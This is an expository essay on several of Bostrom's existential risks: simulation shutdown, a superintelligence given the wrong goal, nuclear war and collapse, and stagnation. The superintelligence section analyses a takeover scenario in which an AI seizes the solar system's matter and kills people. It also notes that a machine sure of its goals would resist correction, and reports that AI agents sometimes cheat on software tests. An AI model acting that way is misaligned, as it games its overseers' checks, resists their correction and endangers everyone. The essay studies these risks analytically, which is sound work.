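In 2002 Bostrom said almost nothing about how likely a shutdown would be. He noted only that the simulation's operators might act in response to something people did, or for reasons unrelated to people.

In an online discussion in March 2001, Bostrom had suggested one motive for a shutdown. He thought operators would often end simulations that came to need a lot of computing power, which would happen when the inhabitants became posthuman. A posthuman civilization would do far more computing than present-day humans, and the original operators' machines would also have to support any simulations it ran. In the 2003 paper he concluded that if simulating even one posthuman civilization took too much computing power, people should expect their simulation to end just as they were about to become posthuman.

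Hanson, the economist whose work on space colonisation Bostrom also used, agreed that operators would rarely let a simulation run that long. Robert Bradbury replied that operators might be especially interested in how civilizations cope with that stage, which would give them a reason to keep the simulation running.

Bostrom's ranking therefore depends on a second probability that nobody knows how to estimate. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that in 2005 Bostrom put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20 percent. At that figure, the overall risk is 1 percent if there is a 5 percent chance that the operators end the simulation early, and 10 percent if there is a 50 percent chance. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), he still thinks the hypothesis has a substantial probability but prefers not to give a number. He also points out that operators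 could instead limit how much computing a civilization does, or end the civilization without ending the people in it.

Humanity's survival could in principle be evidence that we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine learning that operators always end a simulation if its inhabitants have not built their own within a few years of their first one-megahertz processor. Humans have survived for decades since building such a processor without creating a simulation of this kind, so they could then conclude that they probably do not live in one. But nobody has any reason to believe this rule or any other about when operators end simulations.

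### Hanson's advice

Some people have nevertheless tried to work out how to avoid a shutdown. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) reasoned that anyone who assigns the hypothesis some probability should consider it when making decisions. He guessed at the operators' motives from people's current reasons for making simulations, and thought that perhaps the vast majority of simulations would be made for entertainment.

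Hanson gave the example of a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, which someone in the future has ordered for one evening's amusement. The other guests exist only while that visitor stays and enjoys it. If they knew this, they would try to keep everyone at the party and would not save for retirement. Real people do not know what sort of simulation they might be in, but Hanson thought many of the possibilities supported the same advice. He said people should live more for today, be entertaining, take part in important events and keep the famous people around them happy. He also said they should make their world look likely to become rich, because the operators' history led to rich descendants.

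Hanson also considered whether talking about simulations might be dangerous. If operators end a simulation once enough people in it are confident that they are simulated, people should avoid spreading that confidence. However, if the operators' own ancestors discussed the subject, a simulation in which too few people discussed it might be a less accurate copy of the past.

Bostrom told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who changed their life because of the argument would be "a mad loony". In his milder, considered view, Hanson's points may be sound as far as they go, but they are weak and other considerations partly cancel them. One of those may be his own point about the computing power needed to simulate posthumans. The simulation's operators might be pleased if we seemed likely to become posthuman, but might shut it down if we actually did.

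### Greene's warning about research

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) identified two kinds of research that might lead to a shutdown. The first is running ancestor simulations. If each simulated world can run many more, the demand for computing grows without limit, and the simulators might end the program, as programmers today usually do with a runaway program. They could instead alter the simulated world, for example by making its inhabitants lose interest in building simulations, but this could make it useless for studying history.

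Greene illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent endless simulations within simulations, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running it is worth +1 if she is the original and −1 if she is a copy, because she would then die. Not running it is worth 0.

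The copies think as she does, so her own choice is evidence about theirs. If she runs the program, the original Margaret probably did too, which means there are millions of copies and she is almost certainly one of them. The expected value of running it is then close to −1, so she should refrain. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the situation. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice matter, and some versions give no stable answer. The surer she is that she will refrain, the surer she can be that she is the original and could run the program safely. But once she leans towards running it, she has reason to think it would kill her.

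Greene thinks real civilizations may be in a similar position. If they all refrained from running simulations, there would be few simulations, and people could conclude that they probably do not live in one. This would make the second of Bostrom's three statements true. But nearly every civilization would have to refrain. In the worked example, 91 percent of people live in a simulation even though 99 percent of posthuman civilizations run none.

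Greene's second concern is experiments that test whether the world is a simulation. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014) proposed one in *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*. If the simulation's operators compute space on a grid, the grid might affect the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. A negative result would be only weak evidence, since the operators could use better methods or program whatever observations they liked. A positive result might ruin a simulation designed to show how history would have gone in an unsimulated world, and the operators might then end it. Greene compares running such a test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. He argues that physicists would not run a particle collider experiment with even a 0.001 percent chance of destroying everything, unless the rewards were extreme.

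In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) give several replies, each meant to work even if the previous one fails. The operators may suspect that they live in a simulation themselves, and so want to see what happens when people find out. If they care only about ordinary history, the discovery might barely change it. People would still have climate change and wars to deal with, and many already believe that someone created the world. Scientists in an unsimulated world could also mistakenly come to believe that they lived in a simulation, so the operators might want to study the effects of that belief. Finally, a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because operators who are waiting for the discovery might end a simulation in which nobody makes it.

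These replies greatly weaken the case against experiments, which depends on a guess about what would interest the operators. They are less effective against the worry about running simulations, because the simulations would still use computing power however interesting the results were.

Merely discussing the subject seems safe on either view. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that every civilization probably goes through a period of philosophizing about simulations, so a simulation's operators would expect it. Greene agrees that people in an unsimulated world would have the same discussions.

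### Objections to the first claim

One common objection is that humans may have been born early, before anyone has made a simulation. Bostrom replies that if simulated people will eventually vastly outnumber unsimulated people, and everyone guesses that they came early, nearly everyone will be wrong. His reply works only if people are right to count themselves among all those with similar experiences, whenever and wherever they live.

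Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, objects that Bostrom inconsistently asks people to trust their evidence about what future computers could do while doubting their evidence that they have ordinary physical bodies. Bostrom answers that if people live in a simulation, the third statement is true, and if they do not, their evidence about computers is reliable and the argument holds. This answer defends the claim that at least one of the three statements is true, but it does not show that the third is likely, and a shutdown is possible only if the third is true.

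Others doubt that a computer could be conscious. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert gave a 90 percent probability that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. Even if they are possible, nobody may ever build one. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) argues that people might still be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious.

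In 2025 physicists published two papers that claimed to rule the hypothesis out. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated how much energy a simulation would need just to store its information. Storing the information for the whole visible universe in full detail would take more energy than the universe contains. Storing it for the Earth alone would take about as much energy as converting every star in a globular cluster, a dense group of stars, entirely into energy would release.

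Vazza then tried a coarser Earth, with only enough detail to match what scientists have observed. Very energetic neutrinos, particles that can pass straight through the planet, determined how coarse it could be. Storing this version would take only about as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, but he found that running it at a useful speed would require an unattainable amount of computing power.

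Bostrom replies that operators would not have to simulate a whole planet. They could fill in details only when someone looked, as some video games do, and edit people's memories if anything went wrong. For the neutrinos, they might need to produce only the detector's readings. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on Vazza's paper, Edge and Brown (2026) argue that the paper does not address Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza allows that a universe with very different physics could simulate this one.

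Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, based their argument on logic instead. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system that can express arithmetic, and whose rules a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues argue that a complete theory of physics would have the same limit, so some physical truths cannot be derived by any algorithm. Because a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe cannot be one.

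Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about them. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. No general method can determine whether a pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can still run the game. Faizal and colleagues would need to show that nature does something no computer could do, and nobody has found such a process. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, assumes that no such process exists and proves from this that people could be living in a simulation, even one they run themselves.

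Neither of the 2025 papers refutes Bostrom's argument, because he never required the operators to reproduce all of physics. The replies show only that the hypothesis remains possible, and they do not make it more likely.

### Whether anyone could reduce the risk

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if it is fairly probable and people's actions can greatly change that probability. Shutdown may be fairly probable, but people can hardly change its probability. In a reply published on Schwitzgebel's blog (2011), Bostrom said that the hypothesis had little practical importance at first, and that going further would mean working out why advanced civilizations might create simulations. Without knowing that, people cannot tell whether an action would prolong the simulation or end it.

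Greene's advice not to run ancestor simulations is the most specific proposal, and it is easy to follow for now because nobody can run one. But if operators end simulations because posthuman civilizations take so much computing power to simulate, people would have to do much more to avoid a shutdown. They might have to stay below the posthuman level forever, which Bostrom counts as a crunch, another type of existential disaster.

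The case also shows a limit of defining risk by what people know. Calculations nearly removed the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but no experiment could do the same for the risk of shutdown, because any observation might be part of the simulation. Under Bostrom's definition, learning of the argument could even create the risk for people who had never considered the hypothesis. A subjective probability can therefore justify listing a hazard without showing that it deserves much effort.

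Bostrom lists the shutdown of a simulation as an existential risk, but it does not fit the wording of his definition neatly. In an ancestor simulation, the operators are descendants of people who lived on the original Earth. If they switched it off, everyone in it might die, but intelligent life from the original Earth would continue. Under a literal reading of the definition, this would not be the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom evidently meant the Earth that his readers live on, whether or not it is the original.

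## A superintelligence given the wrong goal

In the next bang on Bostrom's list, after the shutdown of a simulated world, the makers of the first superintelligence accidentally give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, they tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The machine kills without malice, because it needs matter for its calculations and human bodies contain matter.

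Bostrom described the error as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. A subgoal is worth pursuing only because it leads to something else, as buying a train ticket leads to a journey, while a supergoal is worth pursuing for itself. People who ask for a proof want it for further reasons, such as curiosity or a prize, and they want to be alive to read it, but the machine in the example has only their request.

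Bostrom gave this hazard one short paragraph and referred readers to Yudkowsky for more.

### Yudkowsky's two routes to the disaster

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. Bostrom cites version 0.9. Yudkowsky released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, about a month after Bostrom announced his own draft. In version 1.0, Yudkowsky calls the example the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, after a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

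Yudkowsky thought a machine could cause this disaster in two ways. In one, it has a suitable supergoal, such as carrying out people's requests, but does not look far enough ahead to see that its plan would kill them. He compared this to putting on shoes before socks. Programmers could make the machine check simple warning signs, such as how many grams of matter an action would affect, and study the consequences of large actions at length. He also expected such mistakes to become rarer as machines grew more intelligent, because a machine able to rebuild the solar system could surely notice that doing so would kill everyone. He thought that if these mistakes were a serious problem, researchers would first see many harmless ones in the laboratory.

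In the other case, programmers make the proof itself the supergoal, perhaps the only one. Greater intelligence gives no protection, because nothing has gone wrong by the standard of the machine's goal. Yudkowsky said this mistake would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he found subtler versions of the idea common among people who worried about controlling AI. A bare command leaves out its context, which here includes the facts that someone must be there to receive the proof and that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people.

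An invented example shows how much the omission matters. Suppose the machine has a proof that is correct with probability 0.999999, and using the whole solar system to check it would raise the probability to 0.9999999, a gain of 0.0000009. If the machine's only goal is a correct proof, it will go ahead for even this small gain. If its goal also includes preserving human lives, and a single life counts as much as the proof, six billion deaths outweigh the gain by a factor of almost seven million billion.

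Yudkowsky wanted designers to build machines that could regard their own supergoals as mistaken or incomplete. A machine certain of its goals would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to correct them.

### Minsky's earlier warnings

Yudkowsky recalled first hearing the Riemann example, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky had made a similar point before. In a passage from *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) that Muehlhauser quotes in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, Drexler recalled that Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, told him in about 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. Minsky compared this to an infant who learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water.

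The chess example suggests that Bostrom's story doesn't depend on the task being mathematical. More computing power helps with almost any difficult task, so many supergoals could lead a machine to seize the same resources.

Minsky had described the underlying problem years earlier in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984). He warned that it is always dangerous to let servants choose how to reach a goal, whether or not people program them. The more methods the servants may use, the greater the chance that they will misinterpret the goal and that nobody will notice until it is too late. His examples were old stories such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". He thought the greatest danger would come from programs that made themselves more and more powerful, since a small, careless design mistake could lead them to put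 their own goals ahead of people's.

Minsky also doubted that people have clear wishes to pass on. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie might begin by asking the genie what they wanted most. This makes the problem harder than it seems in Bostrom's example, where the person at least knows what question they are asking.

### What the scenario assumes

The scenario assumes that the machine has a mistaken goal, that it is far more intelligent than people, and that its intelligence gives it enough power to carry out its plan.

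The mistaken goal is the easiest part of the scenario to accept, because people often give bad instructions. But only some mistakes could kill everyone. A machine told to work on a theorem for an hour, using only the computer it already runs on, would probably just fail to prove it. A sceptic can reasonably expect engineers to set such limits. However, engineers also have to state the limits correctly, and a machine might satisfy their wording in a way nobody intended.

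The intellectual advantage has to be large, and it probably has to appear before other machines are capable enough to help people resist. Yudkowsky thought AI might pass the human level very quickly because it could improve its own design and add more hardware, and because transistors work much faster than neurons. In a 2006 talk, Bostrom said the danger was easier to see if progress was very rapid, but slower progress could also be dangerous. *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, lists badly programmed superintelligence second among the bangs, ahead of the shutdown of a simulation. Bostrom said the lists were somewhat arbitrary and did not necessarily show the greatest risks at the time.

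Bostrom explicitly assumed the third premise, that intelligence would bring power. He gives his reason elsewhere in the 2002 paper, suggesting that a superintelligent upload could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. Sceptics can object that inventing things also takes experiments, materials, factories and people's cooperation, which a machine cannot obtain just by thinking. This objection is strong against the story about the solar system but weaker against the general danger, because killing everyone might take much less power than dismantling the planets. A machine that could design a virus and persuade or pay someone to make it would not need its own factory.

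Despite these dangers, Bostrom thought people should try to develop superintelligence early, because it could help them deal with other risks.

### Bang, shriek or crunch?

Bostrom's classes group risks by outcome rather than cause, so he listed badly programmed superintelligence twice, as the fourth bang and the second shriek. His ranking therefore doesn't show how dangerous he thought it was overall. He listed people deliberately using the first superintelligence to impose their own values as a separate shriek.

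A more serious problem is that Bostrom's example does not fit his own definition of a bang, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. A superintelligence built on Earth would easily count as intelligent by the standard he set in 2012. He also allowed that posthumans could be artificial intelligences, so he cannot easily exclude the machine on the ground that it is not alive. Earth-originating intelligent life would therefore survive human extinction for as long as the calculating machine kept running.

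The classification therefore depends on what the machine does after it solves the problem. Yudkowsky considered goals that no later event can undo, and finding a proof may be one. Once such a goal is achieved, no further action has any value to the machine. He thought it might then become inactive, settle on some leftover subgoal or act at random. If it shut down for good, intelligent life would have ended and the case would be a bang. It would not be a bang if the machine went on collecting matter to build computers, even though everyone would still be dead.

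In a related endnote, Bostrom asks how to classify a badly programmed superintelligence that lets people live but holds them back indefinitely. He doubts that it could count as a "whimper", because the machine would have to be too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself. Otherwise, he says, the outcome would be a "shriek".

"Whimper" is almost certainly a slip for "crunch". The note belongs to the catch-all entry among the crunches, and the case fits the definition of a crunch, in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. A whimper requires a posthuman civilization to arise first. Bostrom kept the word in the version on his website, although he corrected another endnote there that gave the Hiroshima bomb's yield as 2 kilotons instead of about 16.

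Even with the word corrected, the note describes an odd machine, one capable enough to control humanity forever but too limited to count as posthuman. A worldwide system of automated police might fit that description, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's usual sense probably would not, because it surpasses people at almost everything.

Taken literally, his definitions give these results:

| What the machine does | Class if the machine counts as posthumanity | Class if it does not |
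|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone quickly, then soon shuts down for good | Bang | Bang |
| Kills everyone and keeps running | Shriek | None |
| Lets people live but permanently stops their development | Shriek | Crunch |
| Creates a posthuman society with faulty goals | Shriek | Shriek |

The solar-system calculator belongs in the second row. If it does not count as posthumanity, it fits none of the four classes. Intelligent life survives, so it is not a bang, and it is not a crunch because that class requires human life to continue. The other two classes require posthumanity.

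The calculator is still an existential disaster under the formal definition, which also covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential. A machine that only checked a proof would achieve almost nothing that people value, whereas the copies of the uploaded extremist in Torres's example kill all humans and then live happily across the cosmos. Torres's example is therefore a problem for the definition of existential risk itself, while the calculator is a problem only for the classes.

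### Repairing the definition of a bang

The simplest repair would be to define a bang as the sudden extinction of humans. This definition would include the calculator scenario whether or not the calculator kept running, but it would also include a future in which everyone chose to upload within a few years and lived much better lives afterwards, since no biological humans would be left.

Bostrom could instead count any superintelligence as a form of posthumanity and move the calculator to the shrieks. His endnote suggests that he was open to this. That change would leave very little in the fourth entry among the bangs, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would belong there only if it also destroyed itself. It would also stretch the meaning of "posthuman", which is supposed to describe beings that humans could become, because humans could not become a machine that had already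 killed them all.

Greaves's definition uses expected value, so it does not depend on survival. If the calculator's existence is worth no more than an empty universe, the expected value of the future after its takeover equals the expected value after extinction. The takeover therefore counts as an existential catastrophe whatever fraction she chooses as the threshold, but her definition does not sort catastrophes into classes.

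Torres's phrase about a population "that we care about" works better here. A bang would be the sudden extinction of humans and of any successors we care about, so the calculator scenario would count as a bang and the happy uploads would not. The drawback is that, once machines can outlive humans, people would have to make a value judgement before they could recognise a bang. Bostrom admitted that shrieks depend on what is desirable, but he called bangs "conceptually easy to understand".

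### The scenario and AI in 2026

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote as if programmers would state a machine's goals explicitly. Developers of today's leading systems instead mostly train neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, then reinforce behaviour that scores well on tests or that human or automated judges prefer. They don't write a supergoal into the program, so the exact mistake Bostrom described is now unlikely.

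Training can produce a similar error, though. Developers reward something they can measure, such as passing a set of software tests, because it usually indicates what they want, which is working software. If the system learns to pass the tests by any available means, it has acquired the developers' subgoal without the purpose behind it. This mistake is also harder to notice than one in a written goal, because developers cannot simply read a goal out of a trained network.

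AI agents sometimes cheat on software tests in this way. This supports at least a mild form of the premise about mistaken goals, but it is not evidence that a system could overpower people.

Sceptics can point out that cheating on a software test is very different from killing people, and that developers can correct the failures they notice. People who are worried can reply that a system that cheated in one run in a thousand would cheat about 1,000 times in a million runs, and that a single failure by a very powerful system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected in 2001 that small failures would give people warning. People have now had that warning, but as he and Soares argued in 2025, methods that correct weak systems may not work on much stronger ones.

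Current models also understand requests far better than the machine in the story seems to, which is reassuring. A model asked for a proof can explain that the person would not want to die for it. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this. He observed that the Riemann example is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows the machine's behaviour is unfriendly, and he thought a machine that fully understood human judgement might not need crude restrictions. But a superintelligence could know that its makers would object and still give their objection no weight.

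On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, so it could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. People are content with that, but a machine that valued only certainty would still have a reason to build more checkers, because each one could make an undetected error less likely.

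The proof was not a test of Bostrom's scenario, because Claude did not have the proof as its only supergoal and had no means of turning the solar system into a computer. It also did not work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result does show that solving the problem took far less computing power than Bostrom's story might lead readers to imagine.

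The proof bears mainly on the premise about intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams takes this view seriously but also considers the opposite one, that AI's ability to solve hard math and coding problems may not extend much further. AI might prove famous theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

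There is some evidence for each side. In late November mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If it is correct, proving the hypothesis did not require more than human intelligence. But progress was much faster than many experts expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a group of skilled forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of 2026. People who expect plenty of warning before AI greatly surpasses them should take these errors seriously.

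Neither the proof nor the cheating tests the premise about power. Proving a theorem requires no control over factories, laboratories or people, and an agent that cheats on a task may affect nothing else. No one can safely test the premise in full, because that would mean giving a bad goal to a machine much more intelligent than people and seeing whether they could stop it.

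## Collapse without recovery and permanent stagnation

Bostrom ranked nuclear holocaust second among the bangs, but he thought some people might survive even an all-out war. The war would be a crunch if their descendants never regained modern technology, and an endurable disaster if they eventually rebuilt. Survivors might not know for centuries whether civilization would recover.

### Four reasons for listing nuclear war

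Bostrom asked whether an all-out war would really exterminate humankind, and gave four reasons for taking the possibility seriously:

1. A risk exists as long as nobody can be sure that humanity would survive.
2. Scientists did not know the climatic effects well, and these might include a nuclear winter.
3. Other countries might build even larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. The world had about 2,000 tons of plutonium, some ten times as much as its warheads contained.
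4. Civilization might collapse even if some people survived, and people living in stone-age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than other animals.

The first reason applies his definition of a risk. The fourth describes a crunch, unless the survivors soon die out too. In a note, Bostrom added that people close to the weapons had been more pessimistic than he was. President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, and the mathematician John von Neumann was reportedly certain that nuclear war would happen and kill everyone.

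Bostrom's third reason is now somewhat weaker. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, notes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries could use today. Its own largest war scenario involves 2,000 warheads. However, Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that essentially every nuclear-armed state is modernising or enlarging its arsenal.

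### Nuclear winter and famine

Scientists have learned most about the second reason. Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires might merge into firestorms that carried soot into the stratosphere. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), temperatures would begin to fall within weeks and reach their lowest point two or three years after the war.

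*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites estimates that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a nuclear war. The low figure assumes that India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the high figure assumes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies with 4,400 larger weapons. The estimates use the 2010 world population, so roughly a billion people would still have enough to eat after the larger war. Killing everyone would take something more, such as a breakdown of society that also ruined the remaining farms.

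A nuclear war between India and Pakistan with 500 weapons could leave about 2.5 billion people without food. Bostrom mentioned only the danger to the cities likely to be hit. He may still have been right that such a war would not permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but the harm would reach much further than his example suggests.

These estimates assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt only to a limited extent. Jehn describes other research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. People could move crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed, build greenhouses and grow protein from microbes in tanks. Stored food would last about nine months, so they would have to act fast. Jehn wrote the review with help from ALLFED, an organisation that studies such foods, but he acknowledges that almost nobody has worked out how to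 keep countries trading. Export bans spread during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, when the shortage was tiny by comparison.

Scientists also disagree about whether a nuclear winter would happen. Estimates of how much soot modern cities would produce vary so widely that some researchers consider a nuclear winter impossible and others consider it guaranteed. Ross finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Neither side's results are easy to rely on. Jehn notes that outsiders cannot easily obtain the data and code behind a sceptical study from Los Alamos, and that many of the studies predicting severe cooling use the same underlying climate data.

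The dispute over nuclear winter began in the 1980s between Carl Sagan, who had helped develop the theory, and Edward Teller, who had earlier raised the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Teller argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether the climate would cool. By Bostrom's standard, this uncertainty is a poor reason for reassurance because it makes extinction harder to rule out. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives a range of deaths from none to everyone on Earth. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on the subject in December 2024, and its report is due in 2027.

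### Whether survivors could rebuild

Bostrom's fourth reason concerns the collapse of civilization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause food, water, power and financial systems to fail far from the explosions. These failures would be an existential disaster only if people could never repair or replace those systems.

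Bostrom ranked resource depletion first among the crunches because it might make rebuilding impossible. The first industrial societies used coal and oil that were easy to reach. Much of what remains lies deeper or under the sea, and survivors might be unable to extract it without modern machinery, which they would need fuel to build. Bostrom acknowledged that they would have one advantage over their ancestors if enough written knowledge survived.

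Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, examined whether survivors could repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She considered the resources, skills, population and institutions they might have left, and the "demonstration effect", the advantage of knowing that something can be done because others have done it. She concluded that they could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who has written about how to rebuild civilization, supervised the study, but it is now labelled "outdated research".

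History is a better guide to whether survivors could restart farming than to whether they could restart industry. People invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it could probably reinvent it. The industrial revolution began only once, and other countries then copied it, so it is hard to judge how easily it could happen again. Survivors would find large amounts of refined metal in the ruins of cities. They could also make iron with charcoal instead of coal, but would need a great deal of wood.

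Rodriguez also discusses why extinction seems unlikely in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. If she is right about both survival and recovery, most nuclear wars would be endurable in Bostrom's sense, even if they killed billions of people.

But civilization might collapse more than once. If people had a 90 percent chance of recovering from each collapse, they would have a 59 percent chance of recovering from five in a row and a 35 percent chance of recovering from ten. The odds might also get worse each time, because each new civilization would use up more of the accessible fuel. One recovery therefore would not show that humanity was safe from a crunch.

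### A static government and technological arrest

Progress could also stop without a collapse. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement taking over the world and using advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion. If the movement permanently stopped people from becoming posthuman, the result would be a crunch rather than a shriek.

Such a government would have to be extraordinarily stable. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Humanity might recover even after a government that lasted that long. However, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and better surveillance might make rebellion much less likely than in the past.

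Bostrom thought a society could also stagnate without anyone planning it. Many countries struggle to build institutions that support growth, and progress has stopped or reversed for long periods in many places. But those places could later learn from societies that were still advancing, or be conquered by them. If the whole world stagnated, there would be no outside society to restart progress.

In technological arrest, the fourth crunch, people never become posthuman because the technology proves too difficult. Bostrom did not say whether he meant that the transition is physically impossible or just too hard for people to achieve. If it is impossible, humanity never had the potential to make it and so has lost nothing. The entry makes more sense if the transition is possible but people never manage it, perhaps because each step takes more money and skill than they can assemble.

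Bostrom thought crunches as a whole were much less likely than bangs, and that people should examine them more closely if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

### "Dysgenic" pressures

The third crunch is the most controversial. "Dysgenic", the opposite of "eugenic", means tending to worsen a population's inherited traits. Bostrom suggested that an advanced civilization might need a large enough proportion of intellectually talented people, and wrote that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. If this continued long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species, which he called *homo philoprogenitus*, or "lover of many offspring".

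Bostrom then gave three reasons to discount the danger. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century (the Flynn effect), although researchers had not settled whether important mental abilities had also improved. Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. And human evolution was probably too slow to have a significant effect before other developments made the question irrelevant.

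Average IQ might fall slowly. Suppose parents, counted once for each child, score one point below the average for their generation, and their children inherit half of this difference. The average would then fall by half a point per generation, so a 15-point fall would take 30 generations, or about 800 years. In many countries, scores rose by about 15 points in 50 years of the twentieth century.

Critics object that the entry repeats an old eugenic idea. Early twentieth-century eugenicists also warned that less intelligent people were having too many children, and governments used such claims to justify sterilising people against their will, including more than 60,000 in the United States. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that transhumanism grew out of eugenics, and that the same ideas now influence people trying to build artificial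 general intelligence.

Bostrom repeated the eugenicists' central worry without mentioning what governments had done because of it, though he did not propose controlling who could have children and doubted that the danger would ever matter. He also cited no evidence for the link between achievement and fertility. Even if the link exists, it does not show that genes are changing, because achievement also depends on schooling and wealth. His second reason for doubting the danger is unlikely to reassure critics, since many of them regard choosing children's genes for intelligence as a new form of eugenics. Defenders reply that parents making free choices are very different from a state that sterilises people. Bostrom could have left the entry out without weakening his case, because by his own account other developments would overtake the problem.

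### Is it a disaster never to become posthuman?

The largest objection to the whole class is that even a million peaceful years would count as an existential disaster if people could never become posthuman. Bostrom concluded that without technology, people's chances of avoiding existential disaster would be "nil".

Bostrom acknowledged that his definition implies that a world without technology cannot avoid disaster. People cannot become posthuman without technology, and the definition counts never becoming posthuman as a disaster. The argument does not show how dangerous such a world would be, and anyone who does not regard ordinary human life as a disaster can reject it.

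The choice of definition matters in practice. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 300,000 chance of wiping humans out each year, the risk over the next century would be about 0.03 percent. Bostrom put the total risk at no less than 25 percent and thought technology caused most of it. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction over the next few centuries might therefore agree with Joy about giving up the most dangerous technologies.

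Beard and Torres point out that many of the technologies transhumanists need to reach their goals also threaten humanity. People who share those goals have to learn how to develop these technologies safely, while others can ask whether to develop them at all. Beard and Torres concede that the unpopularity of transhumanist values does not show that they are wrong.

Cremer and Kemp object that the dominant approach unnecessarily combines the study of extinction with a theory of what the long-term future should be like. People who disagree about posthumanity can still work together to prevent a nuclear war. If researchers treat a world without posthumans as a similar failure, they may lose allies who want humanity to survive as it is. Gebru and Torres question the goal of posthumanity itself, because someone has to decide which human traits count as improvements, and eugenicists claimed the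 authority to decide this for everyone else.

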